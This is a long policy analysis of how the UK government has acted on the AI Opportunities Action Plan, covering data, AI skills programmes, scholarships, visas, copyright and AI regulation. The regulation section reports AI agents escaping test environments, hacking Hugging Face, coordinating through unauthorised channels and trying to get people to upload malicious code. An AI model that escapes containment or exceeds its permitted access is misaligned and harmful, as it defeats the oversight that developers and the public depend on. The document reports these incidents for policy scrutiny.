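In R13, Clifford recommended clearing the copyright in a collection of media in advance, so that the UK could license it internationally. He suggested the National Archives, the Natural History Museum, the British Library and the BBC as possible partners. In June 2025, the government responded by announcing the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where institutions can license their digitised collections. By January 2026, it was piloting the exchange with 12 cultural institutions, including the National Archives, the Natural History Museum and the Royal Armouries.

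A national training set would be a single product that a developer could buy under one licence. Somebody would first have to choose the material, trace the rights holders, put everything into a common format and set a price. Tracing rights can be very slow, because an archive may own a letter while the writer's heirs own the copyright. A marketplace leaves much of this work to the institutions and their customers, and contains only what the institutions decide to offer.

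Starting with a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much AI companies will pay for images of armour. But DSIT's progress report gave no figures for the amount of material on offer or for sales. Demand will depend partly on whether the law lets developers train on such material without a licence.

### Smart Data

DSIT's other example of opening up private data was Smart Data, which lets customers tell a company to pass their data securely to another firm they choose. Under open banking, for example, customers can already let a budgeting app read their bank transactions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives ministers the power to set up similar schemes in other industries, and the government is spending £36 million on developing them. An energy scheme might let a household send its actual usage to a service that finds the cheapest tariff.

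These schemes could save people money and help small firms get loans, but they have little to do with R12, in which Clifford wanted researchers and companies to prepare private datasets for others to use. Smart Data moves one customer's records at a time, for that customer's benefit, and doesn't create a dataset for training AI. Clifford had also suggested giving academics credit for making datasets in the Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide universities' research funding, but the progress report didn't mention this suggestion.

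### Data on public computers, and the unmet action

R10 would bring the data and the supercomputers together. Researchers often can't move sensitive records to an outside machine, so they need powerful computers inside the system that holds the data or securely linked to it. Genomics England already offers this on a cloud platform, and DSIT cited it in its January update.

The public supercomputers are further behind, although DSIT's progress report said they had been paired with data and gave health data as an example of what researchers could use on them. In June, Lord Patel asked whether HDRS would have access to Isambard-AI, and Ivarsson could only say that she was "in conversations with the Government". The Edinburgh supercomputer won't open until 2028.

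R10 could therefore be the one data action the government had not met, but R12 and R13 are at least as likely, because DSIT wrote that it was still "unlocking" private data. R13 is the more likely of those two because the government had only partially agreed to it. If R13 is the unmet action, officials counted R10 as met before they had built the links to the public supercomputers.

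## AI skills, scholarships and recruitment from abroad

Nine of Clifford's recommendations (R14 to R22) are about people. Most concern specialists, because he expected Britain to need tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, along with a few leading researchers from abroad. But the figure ministers quote most often, a million AI courses, comes from a programme of mostly basic training for the whole workforce. Clifford barely discussed that kind of training, and only one of the nine recommendations, R19 on making lifelong learning ready for AI, clearly covers it.

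### Free courses for ten million workers

Starmer launched the training programme, now called AI Skills Boost, in June 2025 with a target of 7.5 million workers by 2030. In January 2026 Kendall raised the target to 10 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, with at least 2 million of them in small and medium-sized firms.

Companies provide the courses. The first 11 partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, BT and Barclays, and by early 2026 the OECD counted 23 companies. The shortest courses take under 20 minutes and teach people to use simple AI tools to draft text, create content and do routine administration, according to the government announcement reposted by SWLEP Growth Hub, a business support service. Kendall mentioned six-week online courses for beginners and intermediate learners, and workshops for people in marketing and finance.

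Learners can find courses through the AI Skills Hub, a website that the accountancy firm PwC runs for the government. Some courses meet a standard written by Skills England, the government's skills agency. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) introduced this standard as the "AI foundation skills for work benchmark". Anyone who completes one of these courses gets a virtual badge to show employers. Learners can earn a badge in under 20 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how well they use AI, though it may encourage a nervous beginner to try a longer course.

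### What the million includes

The exact figure was 1,001,147 completed courses, according to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer published with the new target. The 11 partners supplied the data, counting every AI course they had delivered since June 2025, from introductions for beginners to advanced training for machine learning engineers. They included courses taken by their own employees as well as by customers and users of their platforms. The total also covers One Big Thing, a government training drive.

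This is a very generous way to count. Microsoft and Google would have trained many of their own staff in AI without encouragement from Starmer, and some of their customers may not be workers. DSIT said it couldn't break the figure down by partner or course because the data was commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold each company's numbers, but it doesn't explain why DSIT gave no overall split between beginners and engineers, or between the partners' own staff and everyone else.

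The bigger problem is that the government counts courses, while its target is a number of people. One million courses in six or seven months is about 140,000 to 170,000 a month. At that pace, the programme would deliver roughly 9.5 to 11 million courses by the end of 2030. That would be enough only if almost every course went to a different person. If the average learner took two courses, the programme would reach about 5 million people.

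The pace has since improved. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, said on 8 June that the total had reached 1.7 million by April. That is about 700,000 more in three months, or 230,000 a month. At that rate, the programme would deliver nearly 15 million courses by the end of 2030, and could meet its target if people took an average of one and a half courses each. But some of the increase may come from adding partners, whose existing courses then count towards the total. Kendall announced eight more partners in the same speech.

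In April 2026, an MP asked how many individuals had taken courses through the Hub, and Narayan replied that he couldn't answer before the parliamentary session ended. A second question, in May, also covered how officials kept track of individuals. DSIT answered on 5 June that the Hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April, but did not describe any method for counting the people who took courses.

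Those registrations are less than 4% of the 1.7 million courses. The Hub attracted just over 2,000 users in its first seven months, according to PwC UK, so it can't have contributed much to the first million. The relaunch in January helped a lot, and Lloyd reported 55,952 learners by 19 March. But the Hub was adding only about 10,000 learners every five weeks that spring. At that rate, it would have roughly half a million by the end of 2030. The government will therefore have to rely on the companies' own records to show that it has met the target.

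### What people learned

No one has published an evaluation of what the learners can now do. DSIT estimated that training 10 million workers could add over £7.5 billion a year to the economy, assuming that training raises each worker's output by 1%. The average worker produces about £77,000 a year, so each person trained would have to produce about £770 more a year, in some cases after a course lasting less than an hour. DSIT called the estimate "highly uncertain" and promised to monitor the programme so that it could measure the returns properly.

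In April, an MP asked how the government assesses outside providers of the AI training it funds. Narayan replied that the partners deliver AI Skills Boost courses at no cost to the government. Lloyd put the contract for the Hub itself at £4 million, or about £60 for each learner registered by late April. The contract covers the website, research and work to attract users. That isn't extravagant, but value for money is hard to judge without knowing how many of those learners finished a course.

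FE Week, the trade paper for further education colleges, was sceptical from the start. Its article *AI Skills Hub risks copy and paste of past failure* noted that only one apprenticeship provider, Multiverse, was involved. In September the Learning and Work Institute, a research charity, still thought the workforce lacked the skills to adopt AI in a way that would transform the economy. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, put the potential productivity gain at up to £80 billion by 2035.

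### The skills gap

Clifford's first recommendation on skills was to measure the gap accurately (R14). The government can't know how many people to train, or in what, until it knows which skills are missing. But Starmer announced the target of 7.5 million before that assessment was finished. On 14 January 2026, Narayan told MPs that his department and the education department were still "jointly reviewing AI skills needs".

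Under the timetable in the government's reply, R14 was due before the end of that month. Either officials counted it among the 38 while the review was still under way, or it was one of the late actions. Skills England published research on AI skills in October 2025, but the government has not used it to explain why 10 million is the right number, or how many of the 10 million need more than the basics.

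### Scholarships

The Spärck scholarships are the government's response to R18, in which Clifford asked for a programme on the scale of the Rhodes, Marshall or Fulbright scholarships. They pay the fees and living costs of master's students from Britain and abroad. Workplace Journal's *Government to fund 100 master’s scholarships in AI and STEM* (2025) reported that the programme would fund at least 100 scholarships and offer mentoring and work placements, including some at the AI Security Institute. The University of Edinburgh's *AI talent receives boost as scholarships announced* lists nine participating universities: Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, UCL, Edinburgh, Manchester, Bristol, Southampton and Newcastle.

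Figures from three of the nine universities allow a rough check on the scheme's size. Newcastle University (2026) offered ten scholarships, each with a bursary of more than £20,000, and the University of Southampton offered 11, according to its *Spärck AI scholarship programme opens for applications* (2026). If the other seven offered about the same, the first year had roughly 95 places. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Spärck AI Scholarships* refers to 100 scholars over four years. That can't be the national total, because it would mean 25 places a year, and Newcastle and Southampton alone offered 21. It is more likely to be Cambridge's own share, which would make the national total about 110 a year.

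That is similar to the number of Rhodes scholars chosen each year, so the government has done what Clifford asked on size. DSIT promised scholarships for "hundreds" of students in its progress report, which also looks realistic. The budget is £17.2 million, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial selected to deliver new government-backed Spärck AI Scholarships*. If each scholar costs about £55,000 in fees and living expenses, the budget would pay for around 310 scholars, or three years' intake.

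The first scholars were due to start in September or October 2026, but there is no public total of how many did. A scholarship offer doesn't guarantee enrolment. Under the University of Edinburgh's *Spärck AI scholarship programme*, candidates apply separately for the scholarship and the degree, and can be accepted for one without the other. Interviews took place in May, which left students from abroad only a few months to get a visa and move.

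TechGrad, for undergraduates, is larger but open only to UK students. It combines a scholarship with a work placement in AI or a related industry. DSIT planned to recruit up to 350 students for the first cohort in 2026 and then support up to 900 a year.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Places | Known take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spärck | Master's students from Britain and abroad | At least 100 | No figure |
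| TechGrad | UK undergraduates | Up to 350 in 2026, then up to 900 a year | No figure |
| AI and automation apprenticeship | Mostly people already in work | No fixed number | 500 starts by April 2026 |
| TechFirst in schools | Secondary school pupils | 1 million by 2028 | No figure |

Even if every place is filled, Spärck and TechGrad together will support about 1,000 students a year, or 4,000 to 5,000 by 2030. That is well short of the tens of thousands of professionals Clifford thought the country would need. The rest would have to come from ordinary degrees, apprenticeships and immigration.

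### Other ways into AI work

R15, on getting universities to produce more AI graduates, isn't due until autumn 2027. DSIT has committed £7.8 million to help universities develop practical AI courses and traineeships for graduates. Universities are also adding degrees. At the University of Southampton, two of the five master's courses open to Spärck scholars were new for September 2026, one in machine learning and one in robotics.

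Take-up of the new apprenticeship in AI and automation was fast, with nearly all of its 500 starts coming between February and April 2026. But 86% of the apprentices had already worked for their employer for more than a year, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). Only about 70 had been there for a year or less. Retraining existing staff is worthwhile, and quicker than training beginners, but it does little for school leavers looking for a first job.

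TechFirst, the government's £187 million technology skills programme, covers TechGrad and the Spärck scholarships as well as work in schools, where pupils get workshops, careers talks, clubs and an online computer science course. All secondary schools can now take part, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), published in October. The department also brought its target of 1 million pupils forward by a year, to 2028, and said 400,000 of them would be from the most disadvantaged schools.

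The budget comes to well under £187 each for a million pupils. That will pay for an introduction to the subject, but not much teaching. The department also announced 10,000 work placements over three years, enough for one pupil in a hundred. The placements will probably help most with getting a job, so it is a pity there are so few.

Kendall announced free summer AI bootcamps in the North West, starting in 2026, for people who have left school with few or no qualifications. Everyone who completes one is guaranteed an apprenticeship. The scheme is small, but it is better designed than most of the others because the training leads to a job.

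### Women in AI

R16, on widening the pool of people who go into AI, was due in autumn 2026. DSIT did not mention women in the skills part of its progress report. The day before the report was published, Kendall had announced £27 million for TechLocal, a programme to help people, particularly women, into entry-level technology jobs through training and work experience. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced just over £800,000 for four training projects in Barnsley, some of it to help women return to work.

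Both are sensible, but they are mostly for people starting a technology career or working outside the field. The imbalance among AI researchers and engineers is a separate problem, and the scholarships are the government's best tool for changing it. DSIT could easily publish the proportion of Spärck and TechGrad scholars who are women, which would be a better measure of progress on R16 than the amount spent.

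### Fellowships for researchers

In R22, Clifford asked for more Turing AI Fellowships, which fund leading AI researchers. This recommendation was also due in autumn 2026. In September 2025 an MP asked whether limiting TechExpert scholarships for PhD students to people from the UK would make the country less competitive in AI. Narayan replied that "AI Global Fellowships" and the Spärck scholarships were meant to attract people from abroad.

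Those fellowships look like the response to R22, but DSIT left them out of its account of AI talent four months later, so it is unclear how many researchers have received one. Narayan's answer also left out talented foreign students who want to do a PhD in Britain, since the Spärck scholarships are for master's students and fellowships usually go to people who already have a doctorate. Many of the most valuable recruits would be at that stage.

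### Headhunters

Clifford wanted the government to have its own headhunters, as good as those of the top AI companies, to bring a small number of exceptional people to Britain (R20). The main success DSIT reported for the resulting team was at the AI Security Institute, which had hired technical staff who previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Palantir.

Hiring from those companies on public sector pay is impressive, but the recruits may already have been in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several of the others have offices there. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to the Institute strengthens the government without adding to the country's supply of AI talent. DSIT did not say how many of the new staff had moved to Britain for the job.

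The Global Talent Taskforce has a wider remit. It offers what DSIT calls a "concierge" service, which helps leading scientists and entrepreneurs move to Britain and helps companies open offices there. In January 2026 the government doubled the taskforce's resources, brought in private headhunters and told it to start with AI. DSIT did not say how many people the taskforce had persuaded to come.

### Visas

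The government only partially agreed to R21, on visas for graduates of the best AI universities. Clifford had pointed out that graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology and of Carnegie Mellon in the United States did not qualify for the High Potential Individual visa, which lets recent graduates of selected foreign universities come to Britain without a job offer. He also thought the cost and complexity of British visas put off talented people and caused problems for start-ups.

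Immigration policy is the most likely reason for the government's caution. Ministers wanted to reduce immigration and were preparing a white paper, *Restoring Control over the Immigration System*, which they published in May 2025. Agreeing to R21 in full in January 2025 would have committed the Home Office to making exceptions before it had decided the general rules.

The government has since done part of what Clifford wanted. DSIT reported that it had expanded the High Potential Individual visa, the Innovator Founder visa for people starting a business, and the Global Talent visa for leaders in their field. It did not say whether graduates of the universities Clifford named could now apply.

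DSIT said that researchers and academics in fields such as AI would have their visa fees reimbursed, so it accepted the objection about cost, at least for them. But it gave no amounts, and people may still have to pay the fees first and claim them back. It also isn't clear that an engineer joining a start-up would count as a researcher, although start-ups were the employers Clifford was most worried about.

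### The AI and Future of Work Unit

The government set up the AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to study how AI is changing jobs and to coordinate the response across departments. Clifford had not asked for such a unit, and his recommendations treat the labour market mainly as a source of people to build and use AI. The Unit also has to deal with workers who lose their jobs to AI. Kendall acknowledged when she announced it that "some jobs will go".

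An independent expert panel advises the Unit, with members from industry, universities, civil society and trade unions, according to UK Parliament. The Confederation of British Industry and the Trades Union Congress agreed to take part. Ministers should find it harder to dismiss advice from a panel that includes both employers and unions, though that mix may also make it harder for the panel to agree on anything controversial.

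In June, Kendall said a clear majority of the public expected AI to remove more jobs than it created or improved. She announced an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of businesses and unions, with an initial £20 million, to examine how entry-level work is changing and how employers could redesign it. Its first report was due in the autumn. The Unit does not appear to have published any major analysis by December 2026, and it is unclear which department took it over when Burnham abolished DSIT.

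The Unit may soon have more money. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to lead work on "understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry" and how Britain should prepare. This closely matches the Unit's job, so the Unit is the obvious recipient. The money would pay for a substantial research team and regular surveys of employers, which could finally measure the skills gap.

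## Regulation, copyright and the AI Security Institute

By the government's count, about half of the eight regulation recommendations (R23 to R30) had been met by January 2026, the lowest share of any group. The government has also retreated further from its promises on regulation than in any other area. In January 2025 it said it would consult on a law for the most powerful AI models and give the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them, a legal basis in statute. By December 2026 it had done neither, and the business secretary was arguing against such a law.

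Clifford hadn't asked for one. He saw Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and wanted to keep it. He also wanted better-funded regulators, looser copyright rules and more supervised trials.

### Existing law, sector by sector

Britain has no general AI act like the European Union's. Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own sectors. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks that use models to decide on loans, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers personal data in every sector. *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), a ministerial answer to an MP, describes this as regulating AI "at the point of use".

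Relying on existing regulators works well when the harm falls within one sector. A bank must not discriminate against a customer, whether an employee or a model makes the decision, and the FCA knows more about banks than a new AI regulator would. This approach works less well for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector and mostly come from companies abroad.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The ICO was aware of such incidents and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But the ICO's job is to protect personal data, and an escaped agent can do a lot of damage that doesn't involve personal data.

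The government has filled some gaps in regulation one at a time. In the May exchange on Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's tests did not stop Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan told MPs that many of those images were already illegal, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots that those rules had not covered.

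People have to rely on the courts when AI causes harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published its view of how the law of England and Wales would deal with such cases. *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, explains that this view isn't binding. Still, judges and companies have little else to go on until somebody brings a case.

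### What the AI Security Institute has done

The AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Security Institute (R23), and it has. The institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to DSIT. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards.

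Companies let AISI examine many models before release. Its staff give a model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and measure how far it gets without help. They can then warn the developer about weaknesses and tell ministers what to expect. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Two OpenAI tools have since passed the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

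The AI Security Institute has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This is a problem for a system that relies on testing before release, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed model could be freely available within half a year.

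AISI also had an accident in 2026, when an AI agent it was testing did things staff had not intended. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Publishing the results was right, but a national testing body should have had those controls already.

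The government has still done what Clifford asked on money, staff and scientific output. If R23 had covered only these, it would clearly count as met.

### The promised AI bill

The government also made its two legal promises to a Commons committee. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* summarised them for financial firms and reported that ministers would consult "shortly".

The promised bill would put duties on companies, while the promised statutory footing would protect the institute, which is a directorate inside a government department and has no separate legal existence. Burnham moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July without needing a vote in Parliament, and a future prime minister could close it just as easily. An act could also give AISI the right to demand access to models, which it can currently test before release only if the developer agrees.

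By January 2026, 18 months after the election, neither the consultation nor a draft bill had appeared. A Liberal Democrat peer complained about this in a Lords debate (Westminster Brief) and reminded ministers that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies with the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 13 May, which set out the government's planned laws for the coming session, contained no AI bill either. Lewis Silkin (2026) called substantive AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence", and IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association, described digital rules scattered across many other bills.

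*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, described incidents from that summer that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. In one, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel they were not meant to have. Some had tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

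Narayan stressed that all of this had happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. He thought existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented it. That is reassuring about the technology but much less so about the companies, which could have followed best practice and didn't. It supports making some precautions compulsory more than it supports leaving them voluntary.

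His response was mostly money and guidance. It included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to prepare the government for incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as hospitals and energy. He didn't mention an AI bill, a consultation on one, or a statutory footing for AISI.

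The government seemed undecided for the next few weeks. On 23 September Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 8 October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

Four days later, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared AISI's work to that of the four factory inspectors Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws protecting child workers had failed because nobody enforced them. He was right that laws need experts to make them work, but the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, and AISI has no equivalent power.

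The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human control, and how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Ministers then tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

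Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as going much further. She argued that if an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, which would let ministers inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing, wherever it was based. If she is right, the government has acquired some of the powers of an AI bill through this clause. But the clause would still require a link to an essential service, so it would not cover a developer training a dangerous model that no British hospital or power company used.

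In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds then ruled out the wider law, rejecting calls for legislation to slow or regulate frontier AI and saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). There is no sign that the consultation promised in January 2025 opened, and AISI still has no statute. The government has therefore delivered the funding part of R23 but not the legal part.

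### Copyright and AI training

R24 was a recommendation to change the law on text and data mining, but the law has not changed. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model in Britain therefore needs permission from the copyright owners.

The EU's rule, which Clifford used as his benchmark, is looser. The 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, for any purpose, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. For material online, the owner has to opt out in a form software can read.

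The government's consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, offered four options.

| Option | What would change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Developers would need a licence in every case |
| 2 | Developers could mine works for any purpose, with no opt-out |
| 3 | Developers could mine works unless the owner opted out, and would have to disclose more about their training data |

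Ministers preferred option 3, which is close to the EU rule. Musicians, authors, photographers and newspapers objected angrily, arguing that anyone who wants to use a work should ask first and that an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on creators. A photographer can opt out on her own website but has no control over other sites that have copied her pictures. The creative industries also feared for the licensing deals that publishers had begun to sign, since few developers would pay for material they could take for free.

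AI companies replied that nobody can negotiate licences for billions of web pages one at a time. They also warned that if British law made training too difficult, they would move it abroad. A High Court case has strengthened that warning. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, but dropped its main claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the court ruled that the model was not itself an infringing copy, since it does not store the pictures.

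Under that ruling, a company can train a model abroad under looser rules and then sell it in Britain. This somewhat weakens the case for keeping the strict rule, which won't protect British artists from training in other countries, and the case for relaxing it, which won't bring much training to Britain without enough data centres. The creative industries still have the better argument about opt-outs, because an opt-out system needs a reliable way for creators to refuse, and most individual creators don't have one.

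In the copyright consultation, 88% of people who answered the online questionnaire wanted licences to be required in every case, and 3% chose option 3, the government's preference. Campaigners had urged supporters to respond, so the results don't measure public opinion, but ministers could see from them how hard option 3 would be to defend. The House of Lords, led by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, repeatedly tried to add a transparency duty to the data bill in 2025. The government refused, but agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months of the bill becoming law.

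The government published both in March 2026 and gave up its preference for option 3 without choosing a replacement. The King's Speech two months later included no bill to change the rules. The government has moved away from what Clifford recommended. Its decision makes sense for the Creative Content Exchange, the marketplace for digitised collections, because institutions can sell licences only if developers need them.

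The EU's position could also change. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had backed proposals for full transparency and fair payment when AI companies use copyright works, the day before the dashboard came out. The firm concluded that the EU's position was too unsettled for Britain to align with. That is a little generous to the government, because the 2019 directive was still in force and Britain could have copied it at any time. But if the EU does tighten its rules, Britain could more easily be "at least as competitive as the EU" without doing anything.

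### Letters to 19 regulators

Three of the recommendations are meant to build on each other. The government would fund regulators to hire people who understand AI (R25), departments would tell regulators to support safe innovation (R26), and regulators would report every year on how they had done so (R28).

DSIT cited two small funds, a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which also helps regulators develop AI expertise. If 19 regulators shared the AI Capability Fund equally, each would get about £190,000, enough to employ two or three specialists for a year. The government had promised only to discuss regulators' needs, so it did more than it promised. But two or three people on short contracts won't fill the gaps in expertise, some of which Clifford had warned were urgent.

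Kendall wrote to 19 regulators on 28 January 2026, the day before the dashboard came out. Narayan told an MP that the letters asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 with "clear, ambitious goals" for safe AI adoption. The regulators were then to report annually on how their approach had enabled innovation and growth from AI. The timing suggests that the list of unfinished actions prompted the letters. Sending them was enough to meet R26, but R28 depends on the regulators' reports, the first of which would not be due until about a year after the plans.

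Clifford wanted the government to require annual reports, but Kendall could only ask for them in her letters. Many regulators are independent of ministers by law, and this is sensible because a regulator that thinks an AI product is dangerous shouldn't have to worry about growth figures. Regulators may also report what is easy to count, such as meetings and guidance documents. A useful report would show how long a company waited for a decision and what happened to the people who used its product afterwards.

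Six months later, Burnham's reorganisation abolished Kendall's post and DSIT, the only department involved in all of the plans. Each plan was to be written with DSIT and the department responsible for the regulator concerned.

### The AI Growth Lab

The plan recommended that the government work with regulators to speed up AI adoption in important sectors, including through regulatory sandboxes (R27). The FCA already had a sandbox and has since opened a "Supercharged Sandbox" with Nvidia. It gives financial firms better data, technical help and advice while they develop a product. This helps firms experiment, but it doesn't remove a rule that would block the finished product.

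The AI Growth Lab is supposed to let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules. For example, if the law requires a qualified person to carry out each step of a task, a company with software that could safely do some of those steps could apply to test it with real customers. Regulators would relax the rule for that trial only, set safeguards and watch the results. If the trial went well, the government could change the rule for everyone. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* reported that this could mean removing some requirements permanently.

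The lab needs new legislation because a regulator can change its own guidance but generally can't suspend an Act of Parliament. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who likes the idea, made this point in a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). He also thought the government was accumulating so many AI plans that needed legislation that it should put them in one bill.

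The government included the lab's powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech. The bill would also cover other technologies, including medicines, autonomous ships and defence, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*. Ministers cited Singapore and Canada as countries where flexible rules had attracted investors and sped up bringing products to market.

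The most difficult question is what happens after a successful trial. The call for evidence, which closed on 2 January 2026, asked whether success would justify "streamlined powers" to make changes permanent, according to the lawyers Ustaran, Whitehead and Sharif. Such powers would be quick, but ministers could use a trial involving one company and a few hundred customers to justify altering protections that Parliament had debated at length. A short trial can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Temporary exemptions need much less scrutiny than permanent ones, and the bill should treat them differently.

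In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, launched an advisory version of the AI Growth Lab that needs no legislation. It brings regulators together to tell companies how existing rules apply to their products, starting with legal services, and the powers to relax rules were to follow in a bill that autumn, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*. The advice may be valuable to small firms, which can spend months finding out which of several regulators they have to satisfy. But the lab can't relax rules until the bill becomes law, and a bill introduced in the autumn would be very unlikely to have done so by December, nearly two years after Clifford's report.

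### Medical AI as a test case

Medical regulation shows what the British approach can achieve when one regulator has the time, money and expertise. The MHRA polices the market for medical devices and designates the independent bodies that certify the riskier ones. The rules assume that a device stays much the same once it is on sale, but AI products change. A developer may update a tool for spotting skin cancer every few months, and the tool may perform worse in a hospital with different cameras or patients.

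The MHRA's sandbox, AI Airlock, lets developers work through such problems with the regulator and the NHS, using real products. The second phase included assistants that take notes for doctors and suggest diagnoses. The third opened for applications on 6 October 2026 and is about how to monitor devices once hospitals are using them. The Airlock has three more years of government funding and was due to choose its first new participants in November, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

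The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had reached similar conclusions the month before. It wanted new tools rolled out in stages, with continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). It also wanted the public to have easy access to information about the devices, including any incidents. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations.

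"Accepts all 44" should sound familiar after "accepting all 50", and some of the commitments are again only to explore an idea. One of these is staged authorisation, which would let the NHS use a promising tool early under close supervision while its developer gathers more evidence. But the MHRA also gave some dates that outsiders can check:

- draft guidance by December 2026 on how developers should manage changes to a device
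- a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices, and in which risk class
- a full timetable by spring 2027, with somebody responsible for each recommendation

If the timetable is published as described, it will be better than the January 2025 reply to Clifford, which often gave a date only for an update.

The Airlock's history also suggests that regulators can sometimes help developers without the Growth Lab's legal powers. The MHRA ran a pilot and a second phase without them, because much of what developers needed was a regulator willing to work out how existing rules apply to a new kind of product. That work takes skilled staff, and few of the other 18 regulators are likely to have anything like the Airlock, so the £3.6 million capability fund looks even smaller.

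### Assurance and the Alan Turing Institute

Assurance means checking, ideally independently, that an AI system does what its maker claims. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for example, can't easily test it. In R29, Clifford asked the government to invest in assurance tools and help build a market for them, because buyers are more likely to use a product they trust.

DSIT published a roadmap for the industry, set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and backed a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The fund's first round was to open in spring 2026, the government's deadline for R29, so the government could meet the deadline by inviting applications, before anyone had built a tool. The fund is less than a twentieth of AISI's £240 million, although far more organisations buy ordinary AI products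 than develop frontier models.

The government has since taken more interest in checking frontier developers' claims too. In October the Cabinet Office promised to support AI verification, which means confirming how a company actually trained and tested a system, and said details would follow in the coming months. Britain has a good chance of selling these services abroad, but no British law requires AI developers to hire an independent tester. The market would grow faster with such a requirement, just as financial auditors have plenty of work because large companies must by law have their accounts audited.

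R30 asked the government to consider the full potential of the Alan Turing Institute, including its ability to attract researchers from abroad. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair demanding that the institute concentrate on defence and national security, suggested that it needed new leaders, and linked its future funding to reform. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September, after months of staff complaints about its management.

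Kyle had a point, because the institute had spread its work over a very wide range of subjects and the government wanted more from its largest single investment in AI research. But his solution fits poorly with Clifford's aim of attracting foreign researchers, who are harder to recruit for defence work because it often requires security clearance. DSIT did not mention the institute in its progress report, so it is unclear whether officials counted the change of direction as meeting R30.

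### Does light regulation help adoption?

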